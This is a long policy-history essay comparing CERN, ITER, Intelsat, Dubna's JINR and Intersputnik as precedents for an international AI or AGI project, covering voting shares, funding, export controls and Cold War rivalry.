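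West Germany was another reason. After the war the Allies banned applied nuclear physics and reactor building there, and as late as 1948 the American military government refused to let scientists in Göttingen have a small accelerator. By 1950 the United States wanted West Germany to be strong, as a barrier to communism, but tied closely enough to its neighbours that it could not threaten them again. France had proposed shared control of coal and steel for the same purpose a month before Rabi spoke. A joint laboratory would allow German physics to recover while limiting the Germans who worked there to non-military research.

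This also affected the choice of equipment. Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State that nine universities had set up together. It had an accelerator and a research reactor, and many Europeans hoped for both. Rabi wanted to copy only the way rival institutions shared the work. He thought a reactor would break up the partnership, because each government would put its own atomic programme and its private dealings with Washington ahead of the shared laboratory. Krige's later letter, *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005), adds that the French were promoting a reactor, which would have kept West Germany out.

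In *Cern's Early History Revisited*, Schopper (2005), a former director general of CERN, objected that Rabi had mostly summed up what Europeans had already proposed. He also thought Rabi saw the laboratory as a peaceful compensation for the bomb. Krige replied that he was explaining American policy, not assigning credit. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Europeans had the idea and did nearly all the work, but de Rose's failed tour suggests that they needed a sign of American approval first.

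It is harder to say how far American pressure kept reactors out of CERN, because European scientists had their own reasons to exclude them. According to Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of the laboratory, they knew that research on nuclear energy was too sensitive for governments to share. A large accelerator had little or no military use, and no European country was willing to pay for one alone.

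### Votes and money

The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) reproduces the 1953 text. Under Article II, CERN was to have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its results were to be "published or otherwise made generally available". Staff could not take instructions from any government. Members promised to exchange scientific information, but each could withhold anything it thought would harm its security. France and Britain could therefore join without revealing anything about their atomic programmes.

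Each state had one vote on the governing council, whatever it paid. Each state's contribution depended on its national income, averaged over three years. Under the first scale of contributions, Britain and France each paid 23.84% of the costs, West Germany 17.70% and Italy 10.20%. Together, these four countries paid about three-quarters of the costs and had a third of the votes.

Most decisions at CERN needed a simple majority. If all twelve states voted, the seven smallest contributors could outvote the other five while paying only 19.4% of the budget. Appointing the director or changing the scale of contributions needed two-thirds of the members, or eight states. The eight smallest contributors, which together paid 24.4% of the budget, could do either even if Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all voted against it. By contrast, Intelsat's founders gave the United States a veto over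 every important decision, and Forethought's proposed AGI project would do the same.

The large countries had some financial protection. From 1955 no state had to pay more than 25% of the basic programme, and none had to pay for additions to it. A member could leave once the convention had been in force for seven years. The planning estimate for the first seven years was also modest, at 130 million Swiss francs. More importantly, losing a vote might leave a country with an accelerator it did not want, but would not make it less secure. The United States seems unlikely to accept the same voting rule for frontier AI, because a majority of small states could then decide whether to release or pause a system with great military value.

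Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, notes that CERN's council usually reaches a consensus and that members are not guaranteed contracts worth what they pay in. Some members pay from their foreign-policy budgets, which governments are less likely to cut.

Equal votes did not give every member equal use of the machines. Around 1960 some countries could not form even one university group in nuclear physics, while the larger ones had their own accelerators for training scientists. CERN responded by running courses and lending instruments, as Shells and Pebbles describes. An AI laboratory with poorer members would have to do something similar, or researchers from the richest countries would do most of the work.

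### Which of CERN's advantages would an AI laboratory have?

Frazier, an American law professor, thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring countries that agreed on the laboratory's purpose. An AI laboratory would probably need many more countries, as well as companies, and they would disagree about its purpose. Even close allies find it hard to share sensitive research. Frazier gives the example of American law, which bars Japanese citizens from contributing to sensitive scientific work that the United States sponsors.

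Each of CERN's founders also wanted to use an accelerator that it would not pay for alone. Universities and smaller countries are in a similar position with AI. An American task force proposed a national computing resource for AI researchers that would cost $2.6 billion to set up and nearly $1 billion a year to run, at a time when Meta alone was planning to spend billions on chips. But the companies that can already afford frontier AI do not need a joint laboratory to share the cost.

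The military value of AI is a bigger obstacle. In 1950 physicists could separate accelerators, which governments were willing to share, from reactors, which they were not. General-purpose AI is harder to divide because the same model can help a biologist, write commercial software and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A joint laboratory could exclude weapons projects, but its members could still use what it produced for military work at home. Some AI research, such as building tests for bias or tools for auditing models, is easier to separate.

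CERN could publish everything because it had nothing to sell and little that an enemy could use. Frazier thinks its purely scientific mission also spared it arguments over how to divide revenue. AI companies, by contrast, make their money from models and methods that they keep secret. For security reasons, Brundage and Forethought also both want strict secrecy around the frontier projects they propose, which is the opposite of CERN's rule of open publication.

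CERN had no private competitor either. Its main rival was Brookhaven, where physicists had invented a way of focusing particle beams that made much higher energies possible. They discussed it openly with the Europeans, who used it in their large accelerator and finished ahead of Brookhaven in 1959. A public AI laboratory that published its methods could not expect the same in return, because companies could use those methods and keep their own advances secret.

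Frazier would prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts from many countries review existing research and agree on its findings. Such a body would be cheaper and would not require governments to share their best technology. But the IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each assessment and relies on volunteers, so Frazier accepts that a version for AI would have to report much faster and spend more on recruiting experts. It could inform governments about the risks but would not build anything for them.

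### Lessons from ATLAS

Some of CERN's working methods may be easier to copy than its political circumstances. In February 2026 the CERN physicist Andreas Hoecker described them to developers of open-source language models at a meeting in Switzerland. His talk, *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (Hoecker, 2026), drew on ATLAS, a giant particle detector that helped discover the Higgs boson in 2012. About 6,000 people from 41 countries work on it without formal line management. Each participating institute has one vote on a board that sets policy and elects the leaders.

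Funding agencies mostly promise in-kind contributions, meaning parts of the detector or services, instead of fixed sums of money. An agency normally has to cover the extra cost if its part becomes more expensive. This does not always work, and ATLAS needed about 72 million Swiss francs on top of the 475 million in the original agreements, an overrun of 15%. Hoecker also warned that researchers tend to move from experiments to large-scale production too late, and that expert reviewers too rarely get to stop a weak project.

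He advised the developers to collaborate only when a project was too large for any one group, to work openly by default and to base the project in a stable institution. This is sensible advice for people who already intend to publish their models. The slow pace of physics would suit them less well. Physicists held their first workshop on the new collider in 1984, and it started running in 2008. In a paper on a CERN for AI, Chatham House points out that AI computing capacity could grow much faster, because engineers can add chips and servers in stages. But a joint laboratory's members would also have to decide faster than physicists do, since rival models improve every few months.

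### Would pooling resources be enough?

Defenders of a CERN for AI can reply that AI research need not resemble particle physics. They can argue that CERN worked because countries put their money, talent and equipment in one place, and that an AI project would need to copy only that. Seifert defends the idea in an essay on CERN's origins, arguing that even the most capable people think and build better when they work close together, and that Europe scatters its talent. Frazier has doubts about CERN as a model but accepts much of this reasoning. He thinks an international body could gather more data, computing power and experts, which are all scarce, than a single government's research programme could.

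The reply is most convincing for regional computing centres. A shared cluster of chips is an expensive machine that many groups can use for different purposes, much like an accelerator. Members would have to agree on who gets time on it and a few rules of use, but not on who should control the world's most powerful AI. They could publish some results and keep others private.

Pooled funding also helps the case for a safety laboratory, up to a point. It could pay for experiments on openly available models, and for the benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for assessing harmful biases that Chatham House lists among the public goods companies may neglect. But money alone would not give the laboratory access to the companies' most advanced systems. Chatham House warns that without such access the laboratory would fall behind and find it harder to recruit, and that its staff might notice less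 than safety researchers inside the companies. Giving the laboratory copies of the models would create another place from which they could leak. CERN's institutions would be useful because their broad membership, in Chatham House's view, would make it harder for an industry or a single state to take control of the laboratory.

A public competitor to the AI companies would need money and computing power above all, so pooling these resources would help it get started. It would then have to keep up with companies that could study its published work and hire its staff. CERN offers little evidence on whether a public laboratory can do that.

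Pooling resources helps least with the plan to merge frontier AI development into a single project, because the leading companies already have the money, the chips and many of the best researchers. The difficult part would be persuading them and their governments to share control of the results. CERN's founders avoided that problem by choosing research whose results they were willing to give away.

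## How did Cold War rivals agree on ITER, and what has it delivered?

ITER is the only one of the four ventures that had military rivals among its founders. It grew out of a Soviet proposal to the United States in 1985, whereas no Soviet-bloc country joined CERN, and the United States kept the Soviet Union out of the Intelsat talks. ITER is therefore the best evidence of the four that a joint venture can include both the United States and its main rival.

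Nuclear fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. ITER's reactor is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold an extremely hot gas away from the walls. Its main goal is to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating systems put into the gas, though it will not generate electricity.

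### Fusion before the Geneva summit

Fusion physicists on the two sides already knew each other. In April 1956 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited Britain's nuclear laboratory at Harwell with Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme. ITER's *It just isn't like any other kind of research* describes that visit and the 1958 UN conference in Geneva, where leading fusion researchers from both blocs reported their results. Governments declassified magnetic fusion research that year.

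Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev extended the contacts in 1973. Under their accord, the two countries exchanged staff twelve times a year, six in each direction, according to *Starpower*, a 1987 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. The Americans limited these visits to experiments and theory, excluding technology development.

At the Soviet Union's suggestion, it and Europe, Japan and the United States began a joint study of a large reactor, the International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR), in 1978. Their teams met in Vienna two to four times a year. ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* quotes participants as saying that "things started cycling" and the project never reached the real design phase. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was more favorable, crediting INTOR with producing a useful design without raising alarm about national security.

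The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the American exchanges in 1980 and 1981. Western governments then discussed a joint fusion programme among themselves, starting at their 1982 Versailles summit, but those talks stalled too.

Evgeny Velikhov, who had run the Soviet fusion programme since 1973, saw an opportunity when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In Petrov's interview *Evgeny Velikhov* (2015), Velikhov recalls suggesting a joint reactor to Michael Roberts of the US Department of Energy in a Vienna restaurant. Roberts was sure nothing would come of it. Gorbachev liked the idea and invited Velikhov to his meeting with President Mitterrand in Paris that October, where Mitterrand took up the idea at once.

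According to ITER's official history, Gorbachev proposed the project to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. But *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey and Nall, 1985) records that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had already made the offer to George Shultz, the Secretary of State, on 25 October. William Casey was the director of the CIA, and Julian Nall was its senior officer for science.

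Fusion was the last of thirteen points in the two leaders' joint statement of 21 November. According to ITER, the leaders "advocated the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion, "for the benefit of all mankind". They did not mention a particular machine, a budget or a date.

American scientists had a financial reason to welcome this. Federal spending on fusion had fallen from $483 million in 1984 to $382 million for 1986, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars* reported a week after the summit. Oil had become cheap again, and Congress had begun to doubt that fusion would work. The Department of Energy had no plans to build a large test reactor alone.

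Reagan's motive seems to have been diplomatic. In Degitz's interview *Michael Roberts* (2015), Roberts says he was told that the president liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together.

### The Pentagon's objections

Velikhov said Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his assistant secretary, Richard Perle, were "totally against" the project. Perle asked Velikhov, "What do we need your nuclear fusion for?"

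Opponents of the project worried mainly about technology transfer. Some fusion equipment could be modified for military use, including high-power particle beams, microwave generators and instruments for measuring hot gases. OTA quotes Perle as arguing that Soviet agents had exploited the openness of Western science to collect militarily useful information. Opponents also thought that Soviet scientists would pick up Western know-how by working alongside Western colleagues for years, and that nobody could control this.

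Supporters answered that fusion research had been open since 1958, and that turning fusion equipment into weapons might take as much skill as inventing it. American scientists were already spending billions of dollars to adapt such technology for Reagan's missile-defence programme. An American laboratory official also pointed out that the idea for the gyrotron, a powerful microwave generator used in fusion, had come from the Russians.

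They also proposed dealing with sensitive equipment case by case. If a component was too risky to share, the designers could ask the Soviet Union to supply it, restrict its use or redesign the reactor to do without it. Alvin Trivelpiece, who ran energy research at the Department of Energy, told Congress that the partners could build the machine without breaking the rules of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Communist bloc. OTA warned that if the partners used only old technology to protect their secrets, the reactor might no longer be worth building.

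In its fact sheet for the summit, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), the White House promised to follow the COCOM rules strictly. Reagan had taken a similar approach in 1983, when he renewed the atomic energy agreement with the Soviet Union and asked officials from several agencies to review each exchange (White House, *Renewal of U.S.-USSR Atomic Energy Agreement*, 1983).

Edward Teller, the champion of the hydrogen bomb, also supported the project. He wrote to Shultz on 20 May 1986 that there should be no objection on grounds of secrecy (Reagan Library, *Matlock Chron June 1986 (1)*, 1986). A colleague at West Point forwarded the letter to Jack Matlock, the National Security Council's specialist on the Soviet Union, and pointed out the "operative sentence". The colleague apologised that Teller had also brought up two favourite subjects, hybrid reactors and the exiled physicist Andrei Sakharov.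 The project's supporters seem to have arranged the letter, but the endorsement was still valuable because Teller could hardly be called soft on Moscow.

These arguments did not settle the dispute, so the government avoided it by proposing only a joint design, which would cost the United States $15–20 million a year for three years. As with INTOR, the partners would produce a common design without developing technology together, but this time they would also cooperate on supporting research. Each partner could leave before construction. The United States also insisted that its allies take part.

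In October 1987, OTA reported that American agencies still disagreed about building a reactor with the Soviet Union. OTA thought the president would have to decide, but no president ever did. The Cold War rivals began designing ITER together, but its members didn't make the much larger commitment to build it until almost fifteen years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### From a design to a treaty

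The Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born* describes a tentative four-way agreement on a joint design in Vienna in October 1987, so the 1986 date on ITER's own pages looks too early. Conceptual work started the next spring in Garching, near Munich, where about 50 physicists and engineers produced a first design by December 1990.

In July 1992 the four partners, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, agreed to prepare a detailed engineering design. The Scientist's *Despite International Agreement On Fusion, Future Of Research In U.S. Remains Murky* (1992) noted that they had still not agreed to build anything. According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, the design work occupied about 240 people for six years and was divided among San Diego, Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan. Each of the three richest partners therefore hosted a design centre.

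OTA had warned in 1987 that the United States might be an unreliable partner. Congress reconsiders spending every year, while the European Community set budgets for several years at a time. An advisory board had also found that the Department of Energy had a poor reputation abroad for keeping long-term commitments. The annual fusion budget fell from a peak of about $600 million (in 1995 dollars) to $232 million by the late 1990s, according to *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress stopped paying for ITER in 1998, and the United States left the project the next year.

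Europe, Japan and Russia carried on with a smaller reactor at about half the cost, and approved the final design in 2001. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005. The project survived the American departure because nobody had started building. If the United States had left after promising a tenth of the parts, the others would have had to make or buy those parts themselves.

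The choice of site then delayed the project. OTA had predicted this from Europe's experience with the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak near Oxford, where a two-and-a-half-year dispute over location almost ended JET. In late 2003 ITER's six partners at the time split evenly. China and Russia supported the European site at Cadarache in southern France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's site at Rokkasho.

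In June 2005, Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in return for a larger share of jobs and contracts than its contribution would have earned, European money for fusion research in Japan, and support for a Japanese director-general. The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, exactly 21 years after the Geneva statement. It came into force in October 2007.

### How the members share the work and the results

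Europe covers about 45% of the construction cost, and the six other members cover about 9% each. Most of this comes as parts that each member orders from its own manufacturers. Members also send staff and pay some cash towards shared costs such as assembly.

OTA explained in 1987 why it was easier for governments to agree to contribute parts than money. The Soviet Union was short of foreign currency, exchange rates moved unpredictably, and governments set their budgets in different ways. Contributing parts also let each government spend most of its contribution at home. CERN, by contrast, takes cash and guarantees no country a share of the contracts. Many analysts thought this policy helped explain CERN's excellent technical record, but OTA doubted that countries with such different economies would accept the same rule.

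According to US ITER, the American project office, the United States receives all of ITER's technology and scientific data in return for its 9% contribution, and may propose and run experiments. A member that invents something while working on ITER keeps the rights to it, but must let the others use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. This free licence does not cover commercial power stations.

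The agreement also requires members to use what they get from ITER only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on for use in weapons. Roberts, who had been so doubtful in Vienna, later chaired the ITER Council's working group on export controls and peaceful uses. Members can accept this fairly light arrangement because a country that broke the rules would gain little military power from ITER.

### What shared manufacture costs

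Members that make parts separately can protect secrets, since each can deliver a finished component without showing the others how to make it. But OTA thought this would suit ITER badly, because the partners wanted to learn from one another and the reactor's systems were too closely connected to divide neatly. In practice, members often share the work on a single system so that several can learn it. For example, six of the seven made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets.

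In an early survey, people who had worked on INTOR estimated that building their reactor internationally would raise its total cost by about 70%, require 15% more staff and add two years. OTA was not sure that these figures applied to other projects, and doubted that cooperation had added as much to the cost of JET.

Sharing could still save each member money. If a country could build the reactor alone for 100 units, a joint version would cost 170, and a member paying one-eleventh would spend about 15. That member would spend more than it would on a national reactor only if the joint version cost over eleven times as much. For Europe, which pays five-elevenths, the threshold is 2.2 times. But every member waits equally long when the project is delayed, however little it pays.

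The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the hot gas, shows how delays arise. South Korea made four of its nine sectors and Europe made five. In 2022 the ITER Organization announced that the edges of the first sectors from Korea were too inaccurate for the planned automatic welding. The cooling pipes of the thermal shields around the vessel also had cracks. Workers had already lowered one assembled module into the pit, and in 2023 they lifted it out for repair.

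A single company with this problem could move money and engineers between factories, but the ITER Organization must negotiate with members' national agencies, which hold the contracts. For years it also lacked money of its own for design changes, so members argued over who should pay. In 2015 the members gave the director-general more authority and a reserve fund.

ITER's total cost is also hard to establish, because members get a fixed credit for each part, whatever they spend on it, and need not publish what they spent. In 2018 an American energy official estimated the total at $65 billion, about three times the ITER Organization's figure. Europe's costs are better known. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global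 market*.

When the members signed the agreement, they expected the reactor to produce its first plasma in 2016. A later plan moved this to 2025. The ITER Organization's 2024 plan schedules the start of research for 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium for 2039, and adds about €5 billion to the cost. The pandemic and the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind account for some of the delay, so shared manufacture cannot explain all of it.

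Assembly has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months early, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July. Europe's last vessel sector had arrived by October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Workers installed the seventh module on 25–26 November, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. The last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

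ITER has delivered a design, much of a very large machine and extensive manufacturing experience, but no fusion. It has also influenced research at JET, which changed the lining of its chamber in 2011 to match ITER's planned materials. Researchers then needed about a decade to regain and surpass JET's earlier performance. In tests announced in 2022, JET produced 59 megajoules of fusion energy in five seconds, far above its 1997 record.

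### Sanctions and competition with China

Russia is still a member despite its invasion of Ukraine. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the European Union's dilemma over relying on Russian expertise and technology for a project it now considers strategic. In-kind contributions make a break difficult because the reactor needs particular Russian parts. One of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets left St Petersburg in November 2022, nine months into the full-scale war, and reached the site the following February.

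ITER has held up better than the earlier fusion exchanges, which stopped for two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. OTA suggested in 1987 that fear of the political damage from abandoning a joint project might hold the partners together. It also recognized that this fear could keep a project going after its technical case had weakened. Russia's continued membership shows that ITER can survive a serious conflict between its members, but cooperation on fusion has not prevented one.

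The United States and China also remain members while expanding their own fusion programmes. An unsigned essay on a University of Texas blog puts Chinese spending on fusion at about $1.5 billion a year, nearly twice the American federal fusion budget. Such comparisons are difficult. When OTA compared national programmes in 1987, three methods gave three different results. But both countries' efforts are clearly growing. In 2025 China set up a state fusion company with about $2 billion in capital, and American private companies have raised billions of dollars to build smaller reactors.

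The Texas essay argues that the two countries should compete where necessary and cooperate on the rest under a bilateral treaty, because fusion is among the technologies least likely to become a weapon. It says scientific cooperation between them has declined sharply since 2018. ITER does nothing to prevent this rivalry, because members can do the same work at home and both countries get the same data to use there. The European Union is also preparing to compete. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a plan to have rules, finance and industry ready by 2034 for companies to build commercial fusion plants.

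### Could AI repeat the bargain?

The long wait for useful results made ITER easier to agree on. The White House did not expect fusion to supply energy until the mid-to-late twenty-first century, and Teller told Shultz that its practical importance did not seem great. The Department of Energy considered the field "pre-competitive", with little commercial advantage to lose by sharing. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their models to the public and to governments, so a partner that shared a new method could lose customers within months.

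Governments also chose magnetic fusion, which has little direct military use. Another approach uses lasers or particle beams to compress tiny pellets of fuel. Its physics is so close to that of hydrogen bombs that the United States kept much of its research secret and paid for it from the nuclear weapons budget. A magnetic reactor could in principle make tritium for bombs, but existing fission reactors already did that. The military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are much harder to separate, as the comparison with CERN showed.

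The partners were also fairly equal. OTA judged the American, European, Japanese and Soviet programmes comparable in effort and achievement, and none could easily afford the next reactor alone. No partner had to give up a decisive lead. The need to do so was one of the hardest problems in 1946, and the country or company ahead in AI would face it too.

Washington and Beijing could use a joint AI project to show that they want better relations, as Reagan and Gorbachev did with fusion. But in the 1980s this symbolic value was enough only for a design study, which cost little and revealed little. An equally detailed design for a frontier AI system would contain many of the methods its developers most want to protect, so even that first step would be risky.

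Ho and colleagues cited ITER as a model for a project limited to AI safety research. Such a project would come closer to the original bargain. The United States and China could jointly develop tests for dangerous behaviour or ways to verify an agreement, without sharing their strongest models. They would still have to exclude tests that revealed how to build better weapons, and they would need results much faster than ITER has produced them.

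## What did the Soviet bloc build in answer to Intelsat and CERN?

The Soviet Union stayed out of CERN and Intelsat and set up a counterpart to each, although it later helped to found ITER. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), a physics laboratory in Dubna, north of Moscow, came two years after CERN. The satellite organisation Intersputnik came seven years after Intelsat. Both gave every member state one vote and relied on Soviet equipment.

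### The institute at Dubna

The Soviet Union first tried to get into CERN. In August 1955 its nuclear physicists, many of whom had until recently worked in secret, met CERN's staff at a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. CERN's membership rules did not mention Europe, so socialist countries could in principle join. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto describe an informal proposal from the Soviet delegation, which CERN rejected, in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. CERN had decided not to admit new members for at least two years, but French and Yugoslav physicists were encouraging Poland to consider joining, which some on the Soviet side suspected was an attempt to divide the Eastern bloc.

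That November Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the department that ran Soviet atomic weapons and energy, proposed an Eastern institute to the Communist Party's Central Committee. He believed the United States had orchestrated CERN and would make heavy use of its results without being a member. He also doubted that helping to pay for CERN's equipment would guarantee the socialist countries access to it in a crisis. Vannikov exaggerated the American role, though American officials had encouraged the project and hoped to learn from European research.

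Eleven states signed JINR's founding agreement on 26 March 1956: Albania, Bulgaria, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, North Korea, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. They signed only four months after Vannikov's proposal, whereas CERN had taken years to set up.

The Soviet Union could move quickly because it already had the laboratories. Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* calls JINR the "socialist analog" of CERN and traces it to a classified Soviet laboratory. CERN Courier's *JINR celebrates 50 years* (2006) describes two laboratories on the site. One had been running what was then the world's largest accelerator, and the other was building a bigger one. The new accelerator started up in 1957 and held the energy record for almost three years, until CERN's overtook it.

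The Soviet Union provided the site and both accelerators at Dubna, and it kept its influence over the laboratory even though the members were formally equal. Each government sent one representative to the governing committee. The first director, Dmitri Blokhintsev, was Soviet and had a Polish and a Czechoslovak deputy. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, finds that only one director in seventy years has come from outside the Soviet Union or Russia, a Hungarian who served from 1989 to 1991. Russia paid more than 80% of the 2023 budget of nearly $200 million, and 93% of the staff are Russian citizens. An equal vote gives a small member less influence at Dubna than at CERN, because one country supplies most of the money and could run the laboratory without the others.

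The institute still did important science. The Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang led an international team there that discovered a particle, the antisigma-minus hyperon. By the institute's own count, its physicists were also the first to make ten chemical elements.

Albania left JINR in 1961 and China in 1965, as both broke with Moscow politically. JINR's *History* attributes delays in modernising the older accelerator to their departure; the work lasted until the early 1980s. The Soviet Union built its next record-breaking machine, which opened in 1967, at a national laboratory in Protvino. Physicists from Dubna worked there, but their own institute no longer had the bloc's most powerful accelerator.

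### Intersputnik

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union, could join Intelsat. But the United States held a majority of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. Soviet officials objected to both. In August 1968, six months before the conference on Intelsat's permanent terms, the Soviet Union and seven allies proposed a draft treaty for a satellite system in which every state would have one vote.

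Nine countries signed the Intersputnik agreement in Moscow in November 1971: Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. All of them except Cuba had also helped found the Dubna institute. Intersputnik's members had equal votes, but it rented capacity on Soviet satellites instead of building its own, so it depended on the Soviet Union for both satellites and rockets.

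By then Intelsat already covered the world, and Forethought describes Intersputnik as tiny by comparison. Intersputnik was small mainly because there was little demand for it. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, such as television broadcasts from Moscow to Siberia and the Far East, and the country's own satellites had carried it since the 1960s. The Soviet Union's allies made relatively few international calls. Regardless of its view of the voting rules, a country that wanted good links to New York or Tokyo needed Intelsat.

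Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973 addressed part of the Soviet complaint by reducing American control, but the Soviet Union still did not join. Even so, the two sides were willing to use each other's satellites for the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow. In September 1971 they agreed to add one circuit through Intelsat and another through a Soviet system.

### Exchanges between CERN and Dubna

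CERN and the Dubna institute became partners as well as competitors. They have worked together since 1957 and made the relationship formal in 1963, according to CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)*. Until 1990, many East European scientists could take part in CERN's research only through Dubna. The two laboratories began holding joint schools for young physicists in 1970 and started their first joint experiment in 1974.

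Hof and colleagues argue that competition encouraged these exchanges, because each laboratory wanted partners who would help it stay ahead. Governments also used scientific exchanges to show off their achievements and sometimes to spy. East–West exchanges in physics continued after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. About ten years later, some CERN staff questioned whether the laboratory should continue its exchanges while the Soviet Union held Yuri Orlov, a physicist and human rights activist, in prison.

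Cooperation with CERN grew closer after the Cold War. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how more than a million brass shell casings from an old Soviet Navy stockpile were melted down and machined into parts for one of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. JINR became an observer at CERN's Council in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

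CERN at first treated Russia and JINR much the same. In March 2022 its Council suspended the observer status of both and ruled out new collaborations with either. CERN Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) adds that CERN had stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with JINR.

The CERN Council let its cooperation agreements with Belarus and Russia expire in June and November 2024. To replace the Russian contributions, CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to run the experiments and another 50 million for upgrades. But the Council kept its agreement with JINR, as CERN's director general reported in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (Gianotti, 2024). According to T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024), an attempt to end that agreement in March had failed to win two-thirds of the votes,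 and Germany's abstention was decisive.

That agreement runs until January 2030, with the 2022 restrictions still in place. Existing projects can continue, but the partners cannot start new ones, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. In 2026, Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* reported that 321 JINR scientists were associated with CERN.

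JINR has its own agreement with CERN because it is an intergovernmental organisation, even though Russia provides most of its money. Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, thinks this status protects an institute that helps the Russian military. Companies in Dubna, where JINR is based, make cruise missiles and drones for use against Ukraine. She argues that JINR has trained staff for these companies and done research with them, and that its scientists could pass on technology they learn about at CERN. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025, and she wants the European Union and the G7 to do the same. JINR declined to comment to Physics World.

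Hryn'ova's evidence for JINR's links with Russian industry comes from JINR's published research plans. Her argument about CERN relies more on what visitors to CERN could learn than on known transfers. Other physicists want to keep the agreement as a channel for future cooperation. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, told Physics Today that JINR should be boycotted if its scientists were discussing with Vladimir Putin how to help the war effort. He expects scientific ties to resume when the war ends.

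Several members have left JINR. The Czech education minister decided on 4 March 2022 to end cooperation, after Russian troops attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (2022). Ukrinform's *Ukraine withdraws from JINR headquartered in Russia* (2022) reports that Ukraine's government approved its own withdrawal that September. Poland has also left. Two members are suspended: Slovakia, and North Korea because of UN sanctions.

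Of the eleven founders, only Russia, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Romania are still active members. China has returned in a looser role as a new "partner country", along with Brazil and India.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China now leads an international organisation for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

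WAICO's founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. At the conference where China announced its creation, Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the Global South, mainly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

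Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no shared laboratory or model, so WAICO is not yet a Chinese-led version of an AGI project. It was also not a response to a Western joint venture, because the United States and its allies had not set one up. China could later invite the governments that signed into a joint project, but their signing alone is little evidence of how much they would contribute.

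### Would a US-led AGI project lead to a Chinese-led one?

The Soviet examples suggest that a US-led project would give China a strong reason to organise its own group. The Soviet Union already had accelerators and satellites before JINR and Intersputnik were founded, but CERN and Intelsat gave it a reason to share some of its technology with its allies under an international name. China also has a large AI industry, worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 by Xinhua's figures. Like the Soviet Union in 1956, it could start quickly by contributing laboratories and equipment it already had.

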